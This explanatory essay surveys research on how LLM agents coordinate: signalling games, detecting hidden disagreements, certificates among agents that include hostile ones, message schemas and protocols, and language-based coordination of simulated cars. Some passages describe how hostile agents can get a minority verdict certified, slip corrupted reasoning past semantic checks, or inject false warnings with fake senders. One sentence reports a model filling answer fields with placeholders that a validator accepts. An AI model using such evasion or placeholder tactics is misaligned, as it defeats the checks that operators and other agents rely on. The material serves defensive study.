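Software can easily sort numbers, find their median and check whether two are equal. But plans written in prose have no natural order, and a compromise between "publish now" and "wait for the laboratory" may be worse than either. Agents can also accept the same sentence but interpret it differently, so identical wording doesn't guarantee agreement.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and another has to guess which. The first agent can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let the second see the animal. A correct guess earns them 10 points jointly and a wrong one loses them 10. They can't agree beforehand on what the light means.

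Let $p$ be the probability that both agents interpret the light the same way. If the second agent always guesses, using the light earns an average of $10p - 10(1-p)$ points, while showing the animal always earns 5. The light is therefore better only if $p$ is above 0.75.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that a lit lamp meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 called "dog" the natural reading. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 points they could have had for certain. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, and the rest of the time it turned on the lamp whichever animal it saw, which gave its partner no information.

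Greater capability didn't reliably help. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually chose to show the animal, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same written principles for coordination led them to choose the safe option consistently. Models do better when one option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more than 20 models often matched or outperformed people at coordinating without communication.

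The misunderstanding is harder to notice when the messages are whole sentences. In an example from *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version written for the language Lua, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch. The charger team could make the same kind of mistake with "hold model B until testing is finished" if one agent is waiting for the twelfth run and another for the laboratory's signed report.

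To find disagreements that agents haven't noticed, Liu and colleagues have a model write multiple-choice questions about the conversation, which each participant answers separately. For the charger team, one question might be which event releases model B. Different answers reveal a disagreement. Asking both agents whether they agree won't reveal it, since both think they do.

Knowing what to ask is hard because disagreements often lie in assumptions that nobody mentioned, so the conversation contains no clue to them. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on invented conversations with planted disagreements, using another model to play the participants. The best model, GPT-5.4, asked questions that found 58% of the planted disagreements, but more than half of its scored questions exposed no genuine one. Its F1 score, which balances these two measures, was 49.5%, compared with 32.2% when it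 only listed the disagreements it suspected.

Another approach is to certify the words that agents have shown they use in the same way, and let them use only those. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) simulated two agents with six colour terms. When their usage differed at random, they contradicted each other 40.7% of the time with the full vocabulary and 1.8% of the time with certified terms. But in 95 of 100 such simulations, no term was certified, so the agents avoided contradiction mostly because they had almost no terms they could use.

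### What a certificate proves

Agents can avoid merging prose by choosing one text from several. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have some agents write answers and others score each answer on five criteria. Software combines the scores using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score sheets, which a dishonest minority can't move far. The highest-scoring answer wins. The method needs an honest majority of scorers and a broadcast system that delivers the same messages to all of them. All the agents end up with the same text, though they may still interpret it differently.

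In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify that agents agreed on meaning. Ten agents running gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, each judged whether the evidence supported claims about the climate, refuted them or was insufficient, and explained why. Two of the ten agents were hostile.

If enough agents give the same verdict, they sign a record of it. A certificate needs signatures from $2B+1$ different agents. At most $B$ of these are hostile, so at least $B+1$ honest agents signed. With two hostile agents, that means five signatures, at least three of them honest. (Xu, Ounis and colleagues still require $N \ge 3B+1$ despite using signatures, because the limit returns when messages may arrive late by an unknown amount.)

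The certificate proves that these agents signed exactly the same record, but not that the verdict is right, or even that most honest agents held it. In one run, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Both hostile agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The software's tie-break rule favoured "support", so the honest minority's verdict got a valid certificate.

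A stricter rule prevents this by certifying a verdict only if it leads by more than $B$ votes, the most that hostile agents can add to it. Such a verdict must also lead among the honest agents. With two hostile agents, the lead must be at least three. Under this rule, the share of runs that produced a certificate fell from 90% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when hostile agents could read the honest agents' messages before writing their own. Requiring a lead of only one vote would have stopped the observed failure with almost no loss of certificates, but it doesn't guarantee the right winner.

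Certifying the explanations was much harder. Software converted each explanation into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then measured the angle between that list and the centre of the honest ones. Honest explanations varied so much that the limit had to be set at 0.992 radians to admit 90% of them. Hostile explanations with the same verdict but corrupted reasoning typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre, so that limit would admit most of them too. In a pilot with ten tasks, every certified result included corrupted reasoning.

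Comparing vocabulary caught 38–80% of corrupted explanations, depending on the type of corruption, while the measure of meaning caught 0–8%, with both set to wrongly reject 5% of honest explanations. An attacker could still evade the vocabulary test by copying the honest agents' words and changing how those words relate to each other. The test also measures only conformity, so ten agents making the same unsupported claim would pass.

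Restricting what agents could write made the biggest difference. In a small test with eight tasks, Xu, Ounis and colleagues limited answers to six words. The typical honest answer's distance from the centre fell from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while the hostile answers stayed at about 0.69. But the honest answers were now nearly identical strings, so a plain text comparison could have replaced the measure of meaning. The charger team could certify "B: hold" this way, but not a paragraph explaining what would end the hold.

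## Would stricter message formats make agents more reliable?

Several formats fall between a six-word limit and a free paragraph. The table shows how the researcher in the charger team could report on model B in four of them, plus a fifth option that people can't read.

| Format | What the researcher sends about model B | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | "B is nearly there, just one run left." | Almost nothing |
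| Prose with a precision rule | "Model B has passed 11 of 12 heat-test runs. Run 12 is pending." | Almost nothing |
| Labelled prose | "Status: in testing. Evidence: 11 of 12 runs passed. Next step: wait for run 12." | Whether every label is there |
| Message schema | A record with fixed fields | Fields, types and permitted values |
| Internal state | Arrays of numbers from inside the researcher's model | The size of the arrays |

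A message schema is a fixed set of fields and types that every message must fill in. In JSON, the record for model B might look like this:

```json
{
  "act": "inform",
  "model": "B",
  "status": "in_testing",
  "runs_passed": 11,
  "runs_required": 12
}
```

Before delivery, a program called a validator compares the record with the schema.

| Fault | What the validator does |
|---|---|
| `status` is missing | Rejects the record |
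| `runs_passed` is "eleven" | Rejects it, because the field takes a whole number |
| `status` is "passed" with 11 runs of 12 | Accepts it, unless someone has written a rule comparing the fields |
| `status` is "passed" with 12 runs of 12, but the last run is still pending | Accepts it |
| The record is right, but the writer takes "in_testing" to mean that customers can use B for now | Accepts it |

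Software could catch the false count only by looking up the test in the laboratory's own database. No check on the record can find the writer's misreading, because it happens after delivery.

A record can be valid and true but carry the wrong kind of information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If each agent reports its probability that the two match, both correctly report 50% whatever they have seen, and the team learns nothing. If they report the connector types instead, the team can compare them and see whether they match.

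Chu and Shen measure this loss as

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

where $R^*(U)$ is the lowest average penalty an ideal reader can achieve with all the evidence, and $R^*(P^*)$ is the lowest it can achieve with only the agents' exact probabilities. (The penalty is the same logarithmic one as in Ao and colleagues' formula for relays.) In the connector example, the loss is $\log 2$, which is as bad as not communicating at all.

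In a fuller version that also involved capacity and temperature, combining exact probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a Qwen3.5 model gave it in all 60. But probabilities were sufficient when three agents each had an independent sensor reading of the same machine. Whether a schema should have a "probability" field therefore depends on how the agents' evidence is related, which the validator has no information about.

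### Defining what a message is for

The `act` field marks the record as information rather than a request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends labeling language-model agents' free-text messages in this way, using eight labels such as *inform*, *request* and *propose*. The labels resemble those of KQML and ACL, the older agent languages described earlier.

The designers of those languages tried to give each label an exact meaning. KQML treated every agent as having a store of knowledge, so an agent that told another a fact was reporting what its own store contained, and an agent that asked a question was querying the receiver's store. Arcol, which France Télécom developed in the early 1990s, set stricter conditions. An agent could tell another agent something only if the sender believed it and could establish that the receiver didn't. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical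 Agents (FIPA) based its standard, FIPA-ACL, on Arcol and relaxed only a few of the conditions.

Arcol's conditions rule out some ordinary messages. If a buyer and a seller have agreed on $5, the seller can't close the deal by repeating the price, because the buyer already believes the price is $5.

In the late 1990s, Munindar Singh raised a more basic objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. Outsiders have no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built differently by different people. If an agent reports rain, nobody can check whether it believes it is raining. So nobody can test whether the agent follows the standard, or work out which agent broke it when a conversation goes wrong.

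Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. A seller that quotes a price commits to honouring the quote for a certain time. Anyone with a log of the messages and sales can check whether it kept that commitment, without seeing the seller's code.

The objection is at least as strong for agents built on language models. Unlike some older programs, a language model has no explicit list of beliefs, and its statement that it is confident is just more output. Software therefore can't enforce a rule that agents may send only what they believe. It can, however, enforce an agent's promise to leave a file alone by blocking that agent's edits to the file. A record of such commitments could have exposed some of the broken promises in CooperBench before the software merged the code. The four-part blocker record is similar because it names who must resolve the condition.

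This works only for commitments with an observable result. "I will check the draft carefully" is almost as hard to verify as a belief.

KQML's history also shows that programmers may not use labels as intended. They replaced many of its message types with variants of *tell*, and incompatible dialects developed. A language model could likewise label "customers need this notice today" as *inform* even though the receiver will treat it as an order to publish the notice. The validator can check that the label is on the list, but not whether it fits the message.

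### What MCP and A2A leave open

Current protocols mostly standardise how messages travel. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

Kutschka and Geiger (2026) explain in *Notation Matters* that MCP uses JSON-RPC, a standard format for calling a program on another machine. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of typed parameters. If a tool for booking laboratory time requires a date, software can reject a call without one. Sander and colleagues classify what MCP carries as structured data, although the description that helps the model decide when to use a tool is prose, and a text parameter can hold any text.

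The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines objects such as tasks, messages and the agent cards that describe what each agent offers. A message can contain text, files or structured data. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* lists the operations, which include sending a message and fetching, cancelling or subscribing to a task. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, a client using version 1.0 must state the version in every request, because a request without one is treated as version 0.3. The client uses the first connection method on the agent's card that it supports, and stops if it supports none.

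These rules prevent many failures between programs from different companies. They would let the charger company cancel a writing task on another company's server, but they don't determine whether "hold B until testing is finished" means until the twelfth run or until the signed report. A2A also lets agents collaborate without revealing their internal reasoning, plans or tools, so an agent has to be judged by its messages and results, as in Singh's approach.

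*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) sets even fewer rules for messages. It puts each message in a small JSON record with three required fields, including one for the format, and is designed for content that is mostly natural language. The message type is an optional text field that each application can define for itself.

### When formats harm reasoning

A schema makes a message easier to check but may make it harder for a model to write well. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions in free text and in four formats, including JSON and XML. Average accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points in all six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Among the four commercial models, the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok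 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained between one and three.

Those figures come from asking for the format in the prompt. Developers can also use constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token that would break the format. In the open-weight models, this raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy slipped from 57.3% to 55.7%. (It was 61.5% in free text.)

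The effect was much worse for GPT-5.4-nano, whose accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when software forced it to write valid XML. This happened because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", all of which a validator would have accepted.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss with a more demanding record. The record had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan also tested a prose prompt asking for the same content, to separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions. The scores below are percentages on 100 hard competition problems.

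| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step in free text | 89.3 | 88.7 | 62.3 |
| Cover the same points as the record, in prose | 89.0 | 80.7 | 53.7 |
| Fill in the JSON record | 88.7 | 52.5 | 34.3 |

Haiku's loss came largely from running out of output tokens before it finished, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning when a model has little spare capacity. But Fan defines capability as accuracy in free text, and Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate there, so this measure doesn't predict which of them will struggle with formatting.

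Unlike Fan, Lee and colleagues found no loss with Haiku 4.5. Their schemas were much simpler, so the difference is probably due to the length of Fan's record. If so, Haiku might perform just as well when filling in five short fields, but considerably worse when it has to write out its whole analysis as JSON.

Both papers found that it helps to let the model answer in free text first and then convert the answer to the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this two-step method was significantly better than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens. In a separate run of Fan's experiment, it raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%.

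A model needs room to reason before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a function call, the model usually wrote only the arguments, without any reasoning, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text. An agent that can send messages only through a tool may have the same problem unless its model reasons before making the call.

### Structured messages in teams

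Those models worked alone, whereas *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that each held part of the evidence for a HotpotQA question. The agents either talked freely or used typed messages for requesting information, sharing evidence and giving a final answer. With typed messages, all five models improved on their original scores, by 1.5% to 28.4%, and used 45–73% fewer message tokens. Qwen-Plus, the best of the five, rose from 55.8 to 59.2.

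The typed messages came with rules for the exchange, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. The benchmark's scheduling task suggests that the rules matter a lot. Five agents had to find a meeting time without revealing their full calendars. Agents running Qwen-Plus succeeded 40.0% of the time when they kept structured notes, and 63.5% of the time when they followed a procedure that moved from a rough search to proposals and then to a vote. DeepSeek-v3.2 improved from 38.0% to 63.0% but used more message tokens, so shorter messages can't explain its gain.

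Bai and Shi (2026) compared three message formats more directly in *MAS-PromptBench*. They tested four team structures on HotpotQA and a programming benchmark, then used two automatic methods to improve the agents' instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Message format | Original instructions | Improved by method 1 | Improved by method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
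| Labelled prose | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Fixed JSON fields | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

The teams did slightly worse with structured messages than with prose under the original instructions, but about as well or slightly better under improved ones. One team's unusually large improvement on HotpotQA accounts for more than half of JSON's lead in the last column, so the results don't show that JSON is better. A team that switches to a schema should also revise its instructions.

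### Shorter formats

Some designers want structured messages mainly to save tokens. *Beyond Natural Language* (2024) encouraged models to choose formats other than prose when reasoning and communicating. Zeng reports that the models used up to 72.7% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

JSON is usually verbose because it repeats field names and punctuation. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) rewrote several short prompts and conversation histories. In four of the test cases, the JSON version was 26–47% longer than the original. Structured prose was 24% shorter on average and kept everything the test tracked, whereas ordinary prose summaries kept only about 60% of it.

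Counting only the visible message can also understate what a format costs. In Zeng's six-handoff relays, prose written under a rule requiring precision was about as accurate as JSON. The strong model used an average of 574 hidden reasoning tokens to write each JSON message and 139 to write each prose message. With those tokens included, prose cost about 63% less than JSON.

Kutschka and Geiger tested two compact replacements for JSON, TOON and TRON, in agents that call tools. TRON's largest token saving (27%) and largest accuracy loss (14 points) both occurred with Qwen3-32B when the model's reasoning was switched off. With Mistral-Small-24B, TRON raised accuracy by 3 points. When the agents also had to write their tool calls in a compact format, errors sometimes made a call unreadable and forced another attempt. In this setup, Qwen3-32B used up to 11% more tokens than with JSON.

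A very compact message may also take more work to read. Chu and Shen had one agent send a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a dense code to another agent, which had to look up one entry. The table fitted into 256 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B read the right entry in 22 of 25 cases when it was allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and in all 25 when it was allowed 32,768. It also got all 25 right with the smaller allowance when the receiver first asked for the entry it needed, which took at most 64 message tokens in total.

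### Sending internal states instead of text

Some researchers have agents exchange internal model data instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores arrays of numbers for each token, called the key-value cache, and uses them to produce later tokens. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) converts one model's cache into a form that a second model can use and merges it with the second model's cache. LatentMAS, from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), lets agents reason in internal states and pass on their working memory without extra training.

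Both papers report that their systems were more accurate and efficient than teams exchanging text. LatentMAS also used fewer tokens and generated output faster. The receiver gets what the sender worked out without either model putting it into words, so a short message no longer limits what the sender can pass on.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* calls its transfer of working memory "lossless", but it would preserve the sender's mistakes too. If the researcher misreads the test database, its internal state carries the misreading to the writer, and a person reviewing the exchange sees only numbers. Xie and colleagues' defence couldn't check such a message either, because it works by splitting text into claims. Companies also can't use these channels with closed models rented from different vendors.

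Internal states are therefore best suited to closely connected agents that one company runs itself, on work where mistakes do little harm. If an agent's output leads to a payment or a public notice, the team still needs a readable record at the point where the system acts.

### Reading the message back

Pilots and air traffic controllers deal with misunderstandings by using fixed wording and confirming messages. Under international rules, a controller uses the word "take-off" only to clear an aircraft for take-off or cancel that clearance, and otherwise says "departure". The rule followed the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crews and the controller had understood radio messages differently before the collision.

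Pilots also read back the safety-related parts of an instruction while the controller listens for mistakes. This gives people a good chance to notice a misunderstanding, but they can still miss it. In the 1990s, researchers analysed recordings of American air traffic control and found that pilots made errors in fewer than 1% of readbacks, but that controllers left a sizeable share of those errors uncorrected.

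A readback could catch the one fault in the charger example that happens after delivery. Before writing the notice, the writer would send back the status it plans to give model B. If the writer sends "safe to use" but the researcher's record lists "in_testing", ordinary software can detect the mismatch and stop the writer. A schema helps here by making the two messages easy to compare, and the writer can still explain itself in prose elsewhere.

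The writer has to state what it will do, not just repeat the message, because an agent can copy "in_testing" perfectly and still misunderstand it. Even then, a researcher that has misread the database will confirm its own error, so catching the false count still requires checking it against the laboratory's records.

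## What happens when vehicles and robots coordinate in natural language?

A readback adds one exchange of messages. The delay hardly matters to agents writing a notice, but a car travelling at 54 km/h covers 15 metres for every second it waits for a reply. Researchers have nevertheless built simulated cars that tell each other in ordinary sentences what they see and what they are about to do.

### The case for talking cars

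In *LangCoop*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each of two cars a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. The cars drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator that most of this research uses. Each car's message starts with numbers, such as its location and speed, followed by short descriptions of the scene, the objects in it, where the car is heading and what it intends to do next. The message is less than 2 kilobytes, 96% less data than sending camera images.

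*Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument for coordinating in natural language. In one example, a car slows down because a cyclist on the right shoulder looks unsteady. The car can report the cyclist, its action and the reason in one sentence of under 100 bytes, whereas the underlying sensor data would take up megabytes.

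Language should also work between cars from different manufacturers. Cars can instead share the internal features of their neural networks, but two networks with the same design and slightly different training data may represent a scene differently, so combining their features can go wrong without any visible error. People can also read sentences, so a human driver could see the same warning on a dashboard, and a driverless car that stops in a construction zone, as one of Waymo's did, could tell the workers why.

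Saving bandwidth is a strong reason to send language instead of camera images, but a weak reason to send it instead of simpler data. In the paper's comparison, lists of detected objects with their positions and sizes also fit easily within the capacity of all three common vehicle radio systems. The case for language therefore depends mostly on compatibility, readability and what a sentence can express.

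LangCoop's driving results are inconclusive. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The best score was 48.8, and the other car in the same test got 33.1. The tests covered only ten scenarios. In the default setup, the cars exchanged compressed camera images as well as text, so these scores don't measure what text can do alone.

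### What cars can already send each other

SAE J2735, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines vehicle messages with fixed fields. Some describe the state of traffic lights or the shape of a junction. The most important for avoiding crashes is the basic safety message, which cars normally broadcast ten times a second. It contains the car's latitude and longitude, its speed in steps of 0.02 metres per second, its heading relative to north in steps of 0.0125 degrees, and its brake status. The receiving car can use these values without a language model.

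3GPP, which sets the standards for mobile-phone networks, also limits delay in its specification TS 22.185. A network must be able to deliver a message from one vehicle to another within 100 milliseconds, or within 20 milliseconds for sensing an imminent crash. These limits cover only delivery, so any time a model spends writing and interpreting a sentence adds to the delay.

A basic safety message has no field for describing a cyclist as unsteady. Natural language can do this, but words such as "nearby" are much less precise than coordinates. Gao and colleagues reply that a message can include distances when they matter, and that many warnings don't need them, such as one telling a car about a pedestrian in front of the black SUV "in your front right". But to say "your front right", the sender must first work out the receiver's position and heading.

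### Whose left?

Suppose a northbound car sees a parked car to its west and reports a car on its left. If a southbound car receives the message and reads "left" as its own left, it looks on the wrong side of the road, because west is on its right.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, write the path from observation to action as

$$r_i = R_i(o_i), \qquad l_i = (r_i, s_i), \qquad a_i = D_i\bigl(o_i,\; l_i,\; \{T_{ji}(l_j)\}_{j\neq i}\bigr)$$

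The model $R_i$ turns car $i$'s recent observations $o_i$ into a description $r_i$. The car adds its position, speed and heading, $s_i$, to make the message $l_i$. Next, $T_{ji}$ has to restate each other car $j$'s message from car $i$'s point of view. The decision step $D_i$ then chooses an action $a_i$ from the car's own observations, its own message and the restated messages.

In SafeCoop, this restatement has three steps.

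1. A model extracts the object, its distance, its angle and a confidence from the sentence. For "a parked car 10 metres to my left", the distance is 10 metres and the angle is 90 degrees, measured anticlockwise from straight ahead.
2. Ordinary code moves and rotates that position into the receiver's frame.
3. A model turns the result back into a sentence.

The second step is simple geometry. Let $(x_s, y_s)$ be the object's position in metres ahead of the sender and to its left. If the receiver is at $(a, b)$ in the same coordinates and has turned by an angle $\theta$ relative to the sender, then the object's position from the receiver's point of view is

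$$\begin{pmatrix} x_r \\ y_r \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_s - a \\ y_s - b \end{pmatrix}$$

For example, the southbound car might be 40 metres up the road. The parked car is at $(0, 10)$, the receiver is at $(40, 0)$, and $\theta$ is 180 degrees, so the parked car's position relative to the receiver is $(40, -10)$. That is 40 metres ahead and 10 metres to the right, or about 41 metres away at an angle of −14 degrees. The parked car is directly beside the sender but almost straight ahead of the receiver, so swapping "left" for "right" wouldn't have been enough.

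The geometric calculation is exact, but its input may be a guess. The model converts "nearby" to 4 metres in one of SafeCoop's examples and 5 metres in another, both with a confidence of 0.3. If the sender meant 15 metres, the result will be wrong too. The conversion also needs both cars' positions and headings as numbers, so a system that communicates in sentences still depends on fixed fields.

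Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid the conversion in *LANTERN*. Their warnings are fixed sentences, such as one saying that a pedestrian is about to enter the lane, and the simulator inserts the hazard's coordinates in the receiver's frame. They trained a driving model to use these warnings and ran it on 120 hazardous routes with and without them. Its average score was 34.6 out of 100 without the warnings and 75.5 with them. A car couldn't earn a high score by braking all the time, because each hazardous route had a matching one with no hazard.

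LANTERN is the clearest evidence here that a warning in words can make a car drive more safely. But every warning in this comparison was true, arrived before the hazard and gave its exact location.

### When the messages are wrong

SafeCoop tested less favourable conditions. Gao and colleagues ran 32 difficult scenarios in CARLA with four connected cars, each driven by GPT-4.1-mini and using LangCoop's message format. In some runs, the researchers dropped messages at random, delivered old ones, or replaced true content with plausible falsehoods.

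| Messages between the cars | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True messages | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| None | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Some lost | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Some delayed or repeated | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| False content, plus fake senders | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
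| False content, with defences | 51.27 | 62.53% | 0.40 | 0.49 |

True messages raised the driving score by 21 points, while false ones pushed it 4.4 points below the score of cars that didn't communicate. Adding fake senders should have lowered the score further, but the score rose by 4.8 points instead, so gaps of this size may be partly chance. False messages clearly wiped out the benefit of cooperation, and they may have made driving somewhat worse than it was without communication.

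The misled cars didn't crash more often than the cars that drove alone. They lost points mainly by completing less of their routes, as you would expect if false warnings made them stop. Stopping early would also leave them less road on which to crash. When messages were lost, the driving score stayed above that of cars without communication, but the collision figures were the worst in the table, so a company that looked only at the driving score would miss the problem. One possible explanation is that a car that receives some messages takes the absence of a warning as a sign that the road is clear.

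SafeCoop's defence has three checks, which GPT-4.1 ran in the main tests. The first looks for harmful content in a message. The second converts the message to the receiver's point of view and compares it with what the receiver's cameras show. The third compares the senders with each other, with the receiver, and with their own earlier messages. Each check gives the sender a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and software ignores senders whose average score is above 2.5. When messages contained false content, the defence recovered 82% of the lost driving score.

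The second check has to tolerate reports that the receiver's cameras don't confirm, because the most useful messages describe things the receiver can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a van. A report of an invented pedestrian could therefore pass. The third check might catch it, unless fake senders confirm the report. The classical limits on how many false participants a group can tolerate assume that nobody can take part under several names.

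Delayed or repeated messages were harder to detect than messages with false content, with a detection score of 33% compared with 62%. The score balances missed attacks against false alarms. A delayed message was true when the sender wrote it, so nothing in its wording looks suspicious. Checking a reliable timestamp would expose many of these messages without any model.

### Learning what to say, and to whom

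Most of the models in the tests above hadn't been taught how to talk to other cars. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice helps, using six accident-prone scenarios in the CARLA simulator and agents running gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In three scenarios, one vehicle can see a danger that another can't. In the other three, the cars have to settle who goes first. Each agent received a text description of its surroundings from the simulator, so it didn't have to interpret camera images.

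When poor cooperation caused a collision or a standstill, the agents took turns discussing what had gone wrong. Each agent then wrote itself a strategy, which software added to the agent's context in later runs. They practised for up to 60 runs per scenario.

| Scenario | No messages, no practice | Messages, no practice | Messages, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking past a blocked view | 0.0% | 4.4% | 94.4% |
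| Red light | 6.7% | 38.9% | 93.3% |
| Left turn | 6.7% | 14.4% | 92.2% |
| Overtaking by agreement | 7.2% | 11.7% | 95.6% |
| Merging onto a highway | 0.0% | 32.8% | 93.3% |
| Leaving a highway | 66.1% | 46.7% | 81.1% |

The figures are success rates. Without practice, agents often failed to tell each other what they needed to know. Sometimes the receiving agent didn't act on a message that made sense to a human reader. Cars leaving the highway did worse with messages than without them.

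Better messages account for only part of the improvement. Cui and colleagues tested the debriefing only in agents that could communicate, so the cars may have gained as much from having a plan as from talking. Agents that reflected on their own mistakes but never exchanged messages succeeded 84.4% of the time when merging. The cars also practised in the same scenarios used to test them.

The agents had trouble understanding complex messages written by other models and eventually settled on short ones such as "hold" and "go", which resemble the fixed wording of air traffic control. This weakens the argument that cars need the full range of natural language, at least for deciding who goes first.

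It also matters which cars talk to each other. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) criticises LangCoop for restricting cars to talking in pairs and for treating every message as equally useful. In UNCAP's system, every car first broadcasts only its position and velocity. A car then asks for details only from cars that are within a set distance and moving towards its destination. The replies include how uncertain the sender is about each object it has detected, which ordinary sentences often leave out. In simulation, the paper reports 63% less bandwidth and a 31% higher driving score.

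In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), cars negotiate over who goes first at junctions, merges and lane changes. When all the cars negotiated with each other, they kept stopping and completed only 10% of their routes. The driving score fell to 9.3, from 47.6 without negotiation. The cars committed few infractions, but only because they hardly moved. Limiting each conversation to cars whose planned paths conflicted raised the score to 77.3.

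Cars that followed fixed traffic rules, without conversation, scored 78.4. The negotiating cars beat that score only after Liu and colleagues added an evaluator that criticised each proposal. Part of the evaluator is ordinary code that calculates the safety and efficiency of the planned paths. The complete system scored 88.5 and succeeded in 80% of the 92 tasks, compared with 72% for the fixed rules, but the two had the same success rate at junctions. A later negotiation system, *CoLMIN* (2026), performed worse when tests included pedestrians and cyclists, who take no part in the conversation.

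### The cost of waiting

SafeCoop's simulator moves forward only after every model has answered, so a model can take three seconds to consider a warning without any car moving. On a real road, the car and the hazard would both have moved in that time.

SafeCoop's checks took 3.10 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4, 0.98 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 0.74 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which detected the most attacks. Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time driving at 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the models was that fast. Newer models may be faster, but these times cover only the checks, and the driving model must then read the messages that pass and decide what to do.

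CoopReflect's agents needed about 10 seconds for each decision, and each decision covered half a second of driving. To speed this up, Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful runs without writing out any reasoning. It took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds per decision, depending on the scenario, and succeeded in 83–100% of runs. In the overtaking scenario with the blocked view, it never crashed but sometimes waited until time ran out.

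In *SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cars exchange estimates instead of sentences to save time. The prototype covers one junction with a blocked view. A small language model in each car estimates how suitable each possible action is. If these estimates are too uncertain, the car requests its neighbours' estimates and averages them, giving more weight to cars closer to the point of conflict. It ignores any reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds and falls back on its own estimates.

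| Source of delay | Delay | Distance travelled at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP limit for delivering a message | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| A decision in SwarmDrive | 0.15 s | 2.3 m |
| A decision by CoopReflect's small model | 0.14–0.45 s | 2–7 m |
| SafeCoop's checks with GPT-4.1 | 0.98 s | 15 m |
| SafeCoop's checks with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.10 s | 47 m |
| A decision by CoopReflect's original agents | 10 s | 150 m |

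SwarmDrive's decision time assumes a fast future radio network that the researchers modelled but didn't build. With the slower radio they also modelled, a decision took 0.22 seconds. Coordination still helped when messages were lost. Cars got through the junction in 95.3% of runs when every message arrived and in 76.9% when 40% were lost, compared with 68.9% for a car on its own.

*Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* answers the objection about delay by arguing that if cars are going to use language models for driving anyway, the delay comes from the model rather than the message format. This is only partly true, because a model takes time to generate each word it sends. CoopReflect's small model took 0.14 seconds in the scenario where its messages averaged 28 bytes, and 0.44 seconds in the one where they averaged 298 bytes.

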